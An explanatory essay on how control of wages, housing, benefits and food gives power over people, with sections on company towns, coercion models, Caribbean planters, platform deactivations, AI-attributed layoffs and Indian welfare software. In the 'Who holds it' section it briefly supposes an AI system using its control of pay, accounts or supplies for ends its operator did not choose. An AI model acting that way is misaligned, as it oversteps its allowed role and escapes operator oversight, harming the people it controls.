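# AI-enabled control over money, food and jobs as leverage over people, and whether economic security reduces it

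## How control of what people need becomes power over them

Economic leverage is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not by controlling something they need, such as a wage, a home, a bank account or food. Employers, landlords and governments have long had it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could add to it, because software can help decide whom to hire, pay and serve, and software that does people's jobs may leave them with less bargaining power. Some people propose reducing this leverage with a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test. Whether that would work depends on where the leverage comes from. Coal towns in the early twentieth-century United States are a useful example because one company supplied almost everything a family there needed.

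### The company town

Fred Mooney was one of the top producers at his coal mine but, by his own account, was always in debt. His employer paid him in scrip, a private money that the company issued and its own store accepted. A magazine published by ADP, a payroll firm, retells what happened next from Mooney's memoirs. He and his wife, Lillian, planned for him to look for a better job in other towns the next time the mine was idle. When Lillian next went to the company store, the bookkeeper had heard about the plan and refused to give her any more scrip. She lost her temper and said she hoped the union would come. By the time Mooney got home, the company had fired him and the family had three days to leave town.

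In the early 1920s, 65 to 80 percent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest, according to Boyd in *The Company Town*. A miner's lease usually lasted only as long as his job, and the company could generally end it on five days' notice. Companies used that right during strikes. The Mountain Messenger recounts that on New Year's Day 1925, more than 200 families in Fayette County, West Virginia, were living in tents and makeshift barracks because the sheriff had begun evicting strikers who were protesting a wage cut.

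Scrip itself probably mattered less than folk memory suggests. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that miners were generally not in debt to the store, and that scrip was an advance on their payday cash. Company stores mostly charged about what nearby independent stores did, because mines competed for the same workers. But Boyd found food prices as much as 15 percent lower in the districts with the fewest company towns, and real incomes roughly 70 percent higher in a district like Illinois. The income figure is rough because his price index covers only food. The two accounts are consistent if miners could move fairly easily between mines but not between regions, as Boyd suspects.

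The house was still important on either account. A miner who spoke out could lose his job and his home together, and Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* (2024) describes this as common when workers tried to organize. Competition between mines put some limit on store prices, but it did much less to protect a family that had five days to find somewhere else to live.

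### Leverage, fallback and domination

A person's outside option, or fallback, is what they would have left after refusing a demand or leaving a relationship. Mooney's fallback was a job at another mine, if one would hire him, and no house until then. The company's leverage came from how much worse that was than the life he already had.

Philosophers in the republican tradition use "domination" to mean being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses that power. This differs slightly from leverage, which is about what the holder can get. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the word to the Roman term *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Philip Pettit's favourite image is a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. You can walk through whichever door you like, but only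 because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* applies this to an employer whom the law allows to fire people at will. However kind the employer is, an employee can choose freely only while that kindness lasts.

Counting only the demands a coal company made would miss the miner who never spoke to a union organizer because he could guess how the company would respond. Nobody threatened him, and no record exists. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The miner fails that test even if his employer never evicts anyone.

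### Threats and offers

A threat means "comply or lose what you have", while an offer means "comply and gain something". Pettit explains why a threat seems to take away freedom and an offer does not. A penalty replaces an option. A miner who could once join a union and keep his home can now join only if he accepts eviction. A reward that he may turn down leaves the original option in place and adds another.

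Deciding what counts as a loss is difficult. Kiener's *Coercion* sets out the standard puzzle, which comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

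Critics object to letting the recipient's preferences decide whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. However that dispute is settled, people come to depend on a benefit and measure any change against having it. A company house is an offer on the day a family moves in. Two years later, the children go to school nearby and the family has no other home to return to, so losing the house would leave them worse off than before they accepted it. The same can happen with a monthly payment, even if nobody planned it.

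Some philosophers go further and hold that a plain offer can coerce. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* describes David Zimmerman's view that a wage offer is coercive when workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and the employers prevent them from having it. Lawrence Alexander objected that this would make nearly every job offer coercive, because any owner of capital could simply give it away and workers would prefer that. Joel Feinberg, whose view Kiener also describes, held that an offer can coerce even if the person making it did not cause the hardship. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him.

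Alexander is right that "preventing" is too loose a word to settle every case, but it is clear enough in many. An employer who doesn't give away a factory differs from one who gets the police to clear squatters off the only spare land, and historians can establish whether an employer did the latter. For the study of leverage, the most useful question in this debate may be whether the person with leverage made the other person's fallback worse.

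### Who holds it

Discussions of AI consider three kinds of actor that might hold this power, and different things restrain each. The first is a state, which might use AI to run benefits, taxes or payments. It can use the police to enforce its decisions, and its citizens cannot easily leave for another state, so the restraints on it are courts, elections and constitutional limits. Pettit grants that any state strong enough to protect people from private domination is probably strong enough to dominate them itself.

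The operator of an AI system is the firm, state or person that runs it and decides what to use it for. When a firm uses AI to manage its workers or customers, they can sometimes leave for a rival, as miners could, and the law can restrain the firm if anyone enforces it.

An AI system could also act on its own account, using its control of pay, accounts or supplies for ends its operator did not choose. The restraint would be the operator, who would have to notice and be able to stop it. Whether such a system could *dominate* anyone is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans tend to hold that only agents with a general ability to act intentionally on beliefs and desires can dominate. Whether or not a system has that ability, it has leverage over a person who does what it demands in order to keep being able to pay the rent.

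### An illustration in numbers

A simple formula, illustrative and not based on data, helps to separate the factors involved. A person has a monthly income V. Someone who controls that income demands an unwelcome act and threatens to cut the income off if the person refuses, which would leave the person with a fallback income of u. The person thinks there is a probability p that the controller will carry out the threat.

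Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. In words, each doubling counts equally: going from 500 to 1,000 a month is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Write c for how much the person minds doing the act. Complying then gives ln V − c. Refusing gives ln u with probability p and ln V otherwise, or p ln u + (1 − p) ln V on average. The person complies as long as the first is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

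c ≤ p × ln(V/u).

The right-hand side is the limit on how unpleasant a demand the person will accept from the holder. If V = 2,000, u = 600 and the person is certain the threat will be carried out (p = 1), the limit is ln(2,000/600), or 1.20. Halving the person's income counts as 0.69 on this scale, so they will put up with something about 1.75 times as bad as that. If they think the threat has an even chance of being carried out (p = 0.5), the limit drops to 0.60, which is about as bad as a certain fall in income from 2,000 to 1,095.

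If the holder also cuts the person's fallback from 600 to 400, for example by blacklisting them with other employers, the limit rises to 1.61 with p back at 1. The holder gains a third more leverage without paying higher wages or making the threat more believable. Because only the ratio of V to u matters, worsening the alternative works as well as improving the job. As u approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, which is a crude way of expressing that people who face starvation will do almost anything.

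People don't always follow the formula. Some refuse on principle, whatever the consequences. Others expect that giving in will only invite the next demand, which makes complying worth less to them and lowers the limit.

### Coercion when the employer can worsen the alternative

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) develops the same idea more carefully, in a model of an employer whose project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level a, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success. Effort is unpleasant, and the employer can't observe it directly. The employer offers a contract with a wage if the project succeeds and a punishment if it fails. At the same time, the employer invests an amount g in "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity documents, friendly courts and strikebreakers. A worker who turns the contract down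 gets ū − g, where ū is the worker's ordinary outside option.

In the solution, the employer reduces the worker's welfare to ū − g, so each unit of coercion, g, lowers it by one unit.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that an employer uses less coercion when workers' alternatives improve. In their model, each unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the project succeeds, so coercion saves more when workers try hard and succeed often. Getting high effort from a worker with a good fallback is expensive, so the employer settles for less effort. Success becomes less likely, and coercion saves less. Formally, the employer adds coercion g until χ′(g) = a/η, where a is the worker's effort (also the probability of success), χ′(g) is how steeply the cost of coercion rises, and η is the general price of coercion. Lower a therefore means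 lower g. A better fallback helps the worker directly and also leads the employer to use less coercion. This result is encouraging for anyone who sees a basic income as a better fallback.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the second gain, the reduction in coercion, exists only because workers' effort is hidden from the employer. If the employer could dictate how hard people work, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on their outside option. A better outside option would still help workers, one for one, but it would give the employer no reason to coerce them less. This result comes from a model and may not carry over to real workplaces, but it is a specific reason to worry about monitoring software, and a less obvious one than the loss of privacy.

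Coercion by one employer also harms other employers' workers, because a worker who escapes may end up with another coercive employer. If half of those who leave do, what a worker can expect from leaving falls below the free wage by the average level of coercion, and if four in five do, the gap is four times as large.

Scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are few, output is scarce and its price rises, so employers gain more from forcing people to work. But wages in towns and other free trades also rise, which makes running away more attractive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that scarcity increases coercion exactly when it raises the price of output by more than it raises what workers could gain by leaving. They use this to explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe when labour was scarce after the Black Death, while falling population in Eastern Europe went with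 more forced labour, the so-called second serfdom. Western demand kept the price of eastern grain high, and eastern cities were too few and too weak to offer much of an escape. The explanation is plausible and the model is consistent with both episodes, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not test it against either. The model also assumes that employers want people's effort, which would be in doubt if people's work were no longer needed.

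### The planters of the British West Indies

A better test comes from the Caribbean after slavery. After emancipation in 1838, freed people left the sugar plantations in large numbers and wages jumped, but by 1848 wages had fallen back to where they started. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) attributes the reversal to how planters used their control over legislatures, courts and police.

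Planters used workers' cottages and garden plots to keep them working. Anyone who left mid-season or refused the long harvest hours faced eviction and the destruction of their crops. Colonial governments kept Crown land off the market, or sold it only in large lots or at inflated prices, and taxed small plots more heavily than estates. Magistrates, many of them former overseers, jailed people for trespassing on abandoned estates. Some colonies paid to bring in indentured workers from India, and several restricted emigration.

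Most of these planters were not monopsonists (employers who can hold wages down because they face little competition for workers). Workers often bargained with planters individually and organized strikes. But a labourer could leave one plantation for another and be no better off, because the law had blocked labourers from leaving plantation work altogether.

To test this, Dippel and his co-authors followed 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913. All began specialized in sugar, under British institutions and a small white elite. The price of sugar then fell by three-quarters. Plantations survived in colonies such as Barbados, where nearly all the land suited sugar, but collapsed in others, such as the hurricane-struck Virgin Islands. The researchers measured planters' strength by sugar's share of exports and compared it with farm wages and the number of people jailed per head, using the colonies' annual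 statistical returns. Because high wages might have caused sugar's decline rather than the reverse, they also predicted sugar's share from land suitability and hurricanes alone, and the estimates hardly changed.

When sugar became cheaper, farm wages fell by an estimated 24 percent where sugar remained the dominant crop. Where the sugar industry collapsed entirely, they rose by 20 percent, and the rate of imprisonment fell by about half. Losing the main source of paid work should have reduced demand for labour and lowered wages there too.

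The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 2015 estimates imply that a complete collapse of planter power would by itself raise wages by about 55 percent. *Labour coercion and outside options*, a VoxEU article by the same researchers, reports a 60 percent rise when planter power is only halved, and attributes about three-quarters of the effect to reduced coercion. The abstract of the published version, *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2020), still reports the rise in wages and the fall in imprisonment but gives no share for coercion. Imprisonment is also an imprecise measure of coercion, since it includes ordinary crime and misses evictions and unfair taxes.

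Hilly islands were bad for sugar and also had spare land where freed people could farm. St Vincent had such land, while Barbados did not. So wages may have risen partly because the land was there, and only partly because the police stopped chasing people off it. The distinction is less important for the question of leverage, because in either case wages rose once people had somewhere else to go. The planters evidently thought so too, since they went to great trouble to deny people that alternative, which in the formula means trying to lower u.

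### What leverage needs

Control over something people need gives power over them only if five conditions hold. The water company in most cities could seriously harm any household by cutting off its water, yet hardly anyone takes orders from the company.

The person must be *dependent*, meaning they need what the holder controls and have no good substitute for it. AI could deepen dependence by doing the work people would otherwise fall back on, or by putting someone's pay, credit and shopping on one platform, much as the coal company controlled its workers' jobs, store and housing.

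To have power over people, whoever controls what they need must also have *discretion* to give or withhold it. A water company that must serve every paying customer has very little discretion, as does an official who processes a pension that a court would enforce. AI could widen discretion, because an operator can change a system's rules for everybody at once without needing clerks, foremen and constables to cooperate.

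The holder must be able to *observe compliance*. Mooney lost his job because a bookkeeper heard some gossip. Leverage weakens when the holder misses refusals or punishes people who obeyed, because both mistakes reduce the reason to obey. If a holder punishes every refusal but also cuts off one in five of those who complied, the limit in the worked example drops from 1.20 to 0.96. AI could make it practical to watch everyone, by reading messages, payments and camera footage that no staff of supervisors could get through. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer with perfect monitoring never punishes anybody, so a record without punishments may mean either that there is no leverage or that it is complete.

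The threat must be credible. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers have to buy guns in advance, because workers would ignore a threat that their employer couldn't carry out. A threat to cut someone off could be more credible if the cut-off happens automatically unless someone intervenes than if it depends on a manager who might relent.

Last, the holder must *lose little* by carrying out the threat. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, lowering the cost of coercion always increases it. Evicting the Fayette County strikers took a sheriff and 20 armed detectives. Jamaican planters found it increasingly expensive to keep people off idle land as smallholdings grew from about 2,000 in 1838 to more than 110,000 in 1890. Closing an account by software costs almost nothing. If AI can do a dismissed person's job, the holder doesn't lose the work either.

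## Jobs: software that hires, pays, dismisses and replaces workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. It has gone furthest on work platforms, the companies behind ride-hailing and delivery apps, where a driver may never deal with a human manager. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and the same methods have spread to cleaning, care work and translation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also counts software that only partly automates a manager's task, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). By that definition, a scheduling program in an ordinary office qualifies.

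### From the data to the dismissal

The process starts with collecting data about workers. A ride-hailing app can record where drivers are, which trips they turn down, what route they take and how customers rate them. A human supervisor could collect the same kind of information only about the few people in view, and would forget most of it.

The software then decides whom to offer each job. Foremen have always been able to give the worst shifts to people they disliked, but the rest of the crew could usually see it happening. Couriers see only their own offers, so they can't easily tell whether a quiet evening is a punishment or a lack of customers. Deliveroo couriers in Italy proved that they were being penalised. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the company because its system cut access to shifts for people who had missed work, even if they had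 been ill or on strike. Because such a rule lowers every absentee's priority, employers no longer need to draw up a list of strikers to punish them.

Many apps also set pay job by job and keep a running score for each worker, based mostly on customer ratings. If the score falls too low, or the software flags possible fraud, the platform may deactivate the account, suspending or closing it so that the worker gets no more jobs. A manager who sacks someone has to spend time on the case and may have to face the person afterwards.

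A platform has much more leverage over workers if it closes their accounts before anyone reviews the decision. Workers who appeal while still working keep their income, but those who appeal after deactivation have to live on something else until the platform replies, and they lose money even if the appeal succeeds.

### Losing an account

In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. So about 15 percent of those surveyed had lost an account for something they hadn't done. Simet and Bacciarelli, who report the survey, give no sample size, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens on platforms generally.

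Their other finding is closer to leverage as the previous section defined it. In research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

A case against Uber gives more detail on how deactivation worked. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch regulator took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026.

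The case covers 2018 to 2022. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems suspended the accounts of drivers who seemed to be taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension. According to the Dutch authority, persistently low ratings led to permanent removal, and no human took part in any of these decisions.

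Uber disputes part of this. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company score its drivers and close their accounts, but Article 22 prohibits software from making decisions alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless an exemption applies, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made unlawful automated decisions and hadn't told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection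 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber's figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out the fraud suspensions. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how much power the ratings gave the company, because it doesn't count drivers who worked hard to stay above the threshold. However, the regulator did not accuse Uber of demanding anything improper in return for keeping an account open. The case is better evidence of domination in Pettit's sense, at least for the roughly six years drivers waited for the regulator to step in, than of leverage that anyone used.

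### Few other employers

How much a deactivated driver loses depends on who else is hiring. Monopsony means that employers face little competition for workers. It is most extreme in a town with one employer, but it also arises when other jobs are far away, are hard to find or require a particular licence.

A monopsonist keeps wages low by hiring fewer people than it otherwise would. To attract one more worker it has to raise the wage, and if everyone gets the same rate, it has to pay the increase to all its existing workers too. If a 1 percent rise in the wage brings in ε percent more workers, the most profitable wage is ε/(1 + ε) of what an additional worker adds to revenue. Workers get 90 percent of that amount if they move easily and ε is 9, but only half if ε is 1.

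A threat of dismissal is also more serious when other jobs are scarce. The previous section's limit of 1.20 applies to someone whose income would drop from 2,000 a month to 600 and stay there. If they could find an equally good job in two months, their average loss over a year would be a sixth of that, or 0.20.

Platform work only partly fits this picture. A driver who uses two apps can switch between them quickly, but usually can't transfer years of good ratings. Hiring software could narrow people's options even where there are many employers. If most of them used the same screening product in the same way, an applicant who scored badly at one firm would probably do badly at the others. This could happen without anyone intending it, whereas Caribbean planters needed magistrates and police to restrict people's options in a similar way.

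### Pay set one worker at a time

A monopsonist that pays everyone the same rate can keep wages down only by hiring fewer people. Setting pay individually removes that constraint. In principle, software could estimate each person's reservation wage, the lowest wage at which they will take a job, and offer slightly more. The app has a record of every offer a worker has accepted, and someone who accepts poor offers late at night in the last week of the month presumably needs the money.

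People with bad enough alternatives may accept very low pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. More than half had gone a full day in the past year without a proper meal because they couldn't afford one. Most delivery platforms in France classify their workers as self-employed, so the minimum wage does not apply to them.

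It is hard for outsiders to tell whether platforms set pay according to how badly someone needs work. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collected trip data from American drivers, describes Uber's move in many places from fixed rates per mile and per minute to "upfront pricing", in which an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip. Uber doesn't publish when or where it made the change, and it acknowledges on its website that it may test prices in ways it doesn't describe. The project therefore couldn't separate trips under the old system from those under the new one.

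In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and Datta (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse British data on 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The data covered periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm varies fares and pay from trip to trip. Afterwards, pay was lower and less predictable, Uber kept a larger cut, drivers spent more time waiting for jobs, and inequality between drivers grew.

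The study covers many trips, but the 258 drivers who agreed to share their data with researchers and organisers may not be typical. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes at the time, such as the number of drivers on the road. The results don't show that the algorithm was estimating anyone's reservation wage, because pay could also have become more unequal if some drivers learned the new system faster. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that drivers as a group gained from the change.

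### The employers' case

Employers can reply that human managers, like the ones who sacked Fred Mooney over gossip, can be spiteful, tired or prejudiced, and that a worker often can't prove it. Software applies the same rule to everyone and leaves a record, which helps a court or regulator examine the rule. Platforms also have to protect passengers from drivers who inflate fares. Uber says its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions.

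This is a good argument against spite and favouritism. It is weaker on mistakes, since software can consistently apply a bad rule, or apply a good rule to bad data. The Texas survey suggests that mistakes are common. Human managers might do no better. A fair comparison would need the share of their dismissals that turn out to be wrong, which Simet and Bacciarelli don't give.

The problem in Bologna was that the system consistently treated sick and striking couriers like those who hadn't bothered to turn up. A foreman would have known the difference, though he might well have treated the striker worse. Binns and colleagues found that drivers' earnings became less predictable and more unequal after the algorithm took over pay, which weakens the employers' case.

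Automation also transfers discretion from junior managers to whoever writes the rules. When software dismisses workers whose ratings fall below a threshold, the person who sets the threshold holds power that a depot manager used to have. This may protect workers from a manager who abuses that power, but leave them more exposed to the company.

### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the EU's main attempt to limit this kind of power. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, anyone whose work a platform controls counts as an employee by default, and a company that disagrees has to prove its case. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

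Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can demand an explanation and a review. According to a summary by Equinet (2024), a network of European equality bodies, if a decision infringed workers' rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The staff who oversee the systems are protected from retaliation, which matters because they may have to tell their employer that its software is wrong.

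These rules affect several sources of leverage. Requiring a human decision makes it slower and more expensive to cut people off, and requiring an explanation makes it harder to do so for no reason. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel to talk and organise. However, a courier who is already missing meals may still have to wait two weeks, which is a long time to go without enough food.

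Much will depend on what counts as a human decision. An employee who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording but change very little. In draft guidance on the GDPR, the Dutch data protection authority proposed that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when warranted. Workers also need to know their rights. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware that they could ask for human intervention.

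Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the implementation process to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for its delay on a directive that protects whistleblowers.

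Implementation may still leave gaps. In German food delivery, a courier's legal employer is sometimes a subcontractor, so employee status gives the courier rights against a firm that may not control the app. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly, an idea the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has also raised.

The directive covers only platform work, so an office or warehouse employee has to rely on the GDPR and national labour law. The GDPR's protection could weaken, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company would no longer be barred from deciding by software alone just because a human could make the decision. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have been different under that text. Fines are also less certain than the announced total suggests, since companies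 have overturned or are still contesting close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion announced under the GDPR.

### Bargaining under the threat of replacement

None of these rules stops an employer from replacing people with software. The possibility of replacement can weaken workers' bargaining position before anyone loses a job, because it gives the employer a better alternative if negotiations fail.

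A standard bargaining model shows how. Suppose an employee produces y a month for a firm and would have u if they left, while the firm would make f without them. If the employee gets a share β of the gain from working together, the wage is

w = u + β(y − f − u).

If y = 3,400 and u = 600, the two sides split the gain equally, and the work wouldn't get done without the employee, then f is zero and the wage is 2,000. If an AI system can then do the job less well, but still leave the firm with 1,000 a month after costs, f rises to 1,000. The firm still prefers the human, so there is no layoff to count, but the gain from keeping them shrinks from 2,800 to 1,800 and the wage falls to 1,500.

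A lower wage leaves the employee with less to lose, which reduces the firm's leverage. On the earlier scale, the limit drops from 1.20 to 0.92. The firm pays less, but the employee is somewhat freer to refuse other demands. If rival employers can buy the same system, however, the employee's alternatives get worse too. If u falls to 400, the wage becomes 1,400 and the limit rises to 1.25. The employee then earns 30 percent less than at the start and is slightly easier to pressure.

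If a contract holds the wage at 2,000, the firm can still use its advantage by threatening to dismiss the employee. Dismissal used to cost the firm 1,400 a month in lost profit and now costs 400, so the threat is easier to believe. A union's strike also puts less pressure on an employer whose software can cover some of the work, and this effect would be far larger if automation left few jobs that needed people.

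AI can also push wages up. If it makes the employee more productive and raises y by 1,000 as well, the wage in the example returns to 2,000. Workers who overestimate what the software can do may accept lower wages than they could have got, so employers can gain by exaggerating its abilities. The numbers in the example are invented, and the split between the two sides is an assumption. A real test would compare pay settlements for similar workers whose jobs AI can do to different degrees, and would have to separate the effect of the threat of replacement from that of an ordinary fall in demand for their work.

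### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figures on replacement come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. It tracks the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. By its count, US-based employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They announced 692,510 over the first eleven months of the year, 41 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025.

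Employers attributed 20,992 of the November job cuts, or 28 percent, to AI, according to Challenger figures published by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the year so far, or 21 percent. That is about two-thirds of the 214,218 recorded since Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

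The figures show that employers are blaming AI for job cuts much more often, but not whether AI caused them. One executive may prefer to tell investors that the company is automating than that sales are weak, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid a row with staff. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn't buying* (2026) relays a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast: an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes.

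The series is also erratic. November's AI total was more than sixteen times October's, which suggests that a few large announcements can change the monthly figure greatly. The series counts plans, some of which will take years or never happen, and leaves out jobs that employers quietly decide not to fill. It also doesn't subtract new hiring, and hiring plans are up 36 percent this year. The wider US labour market weakened in November, when employers cut 6,000 jobs instead of adding the 90,000 that forecasters expected, but unemployment was only 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

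An announced plan to cut jobs can affect bargaining long before a company carries it out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Until then, those workers will have to negotiate their pay without knowing which of them the company intends to keep.

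## Money and food: software that decides who is paid and who is fed

People who lose their wages often fall back on a government payment or a food ration, and software increasingly decides whether they get it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, break the process into steps. The government tests whether someone is eligible, checks that the person who turns up is the one it approved, and authorises an agent, such as a shopkeeper or bank clerk, to hand over the food or cash. Someone can lose the benefit at any of these steps, and a bank can freeze money even after it arrives.

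A family goes just as hungry if it loses its rice because a machine misread a fingerprint as it does if it loses the rice for voting the wrong way, but obeying would have prevented the loss only in the second case. An error therefore doesn't directly give anyone leverage, though it may do so indirectly if people who know how easily they could be removed from the list become wary of annoying the officials who manage it.

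### Getting onto the list

Bismillah Bee is a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. In 2021 the Indian state of Telangana refused to renew her food card because software had tagged her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as the owner of a car that belonged to Syed Hyder Ali. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) traces the mistake to Samagra Vedika, a system that uses machine learning to match people across up to 30 government databases. Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence. After Bee tracked down the car's real owner, officials admitted the mistake but turned her down again, wrongly saying her income was too high.

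A fairly modest kind of AI did the matching, and the harm came from an error that officials then defended. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-check some 1.9 million cards it had cancelled since 2016. About 492,000 families applied. By July, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. At that rate, about 37,000 of the families who applied would get their cards back. The approval rate across all cancelled cards could be lower, since families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, but some eligible families may never have heard about the re-check.

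Jayesh Ranjan, who runs the state's information technology department, said the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious argument in a country where officials and dealers have stolen a great deal of subsidised food. It would be stronger if outsiders could inspect the software that replaced those checks, but the state refused to release the code because it said the company that built it had rights over it.

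American states are also adopting AI for food aid and other benefits. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), people a system wrongly rejects can go months without help, and developers often don't have to explain how their products work. In *Austerity Intelligence*, De Liban (2025) describes clients with quadriplegia who lost hours of home care because software gave them fewer than the state's nurse had a year earlier. He calls all automated benefit systems AI, though some only apply a fixed formula.

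De Liban, who spent 12 years as a legal aid lawyer, argues that voting, going to meetings and suing the government all take time and money, and that people who spend weeks trying to get their benefits back have little of either. He does not measure the effect, but if he is right, errors can weaken people's ability to resist the government even when no official has demanded anything from them.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

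India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration dealers. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began giving dealers machines that check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. This kind of automated matching long predates today's AI.

Muralidharan and colleagues arranged with the state to introduce the machines in a random order across 132 sub-districts, and carried out more than 14,000 household interviews. On average, households in places with the machines got as much grain as households elsewhere, and about 20 percent of what people were entitled to went missing in both groups. But about 23 percent of beneficiaries had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the checks began, and they received about 10 percent less. People also made more wasted trips to the shop.

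The fingerprint machines didn't reduce theft, because dealers rarely stole by inventing customers. At most 3 percent of ration cards were fake, according to Drèze in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. Dealers more often took a real customer's fingerprint and then handed over less than the full ration, which an identity check can't detect.

In July 2017 the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. A dealer who gave out 70 kilograms of a 100-kilogram allocation would get only 70 kilograms the next month. The state also applied the rule to past months. According to its records, the average dealer in the areas that got the machines first was holding about a month's worth of undistributed grain, so the state cut new deliveries to match. But many dealers had already sold that grain or let it spoil.

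In the first month, the value of the grain the state sent out fell by 31 percent, and the share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of the reduction came from grain that dealers had been diverting and 30 percent from legitimate rations. Drèze estimates that households bore 49 percent of the reduction over the four months before the state dropped the policy. The published study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), concludes that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

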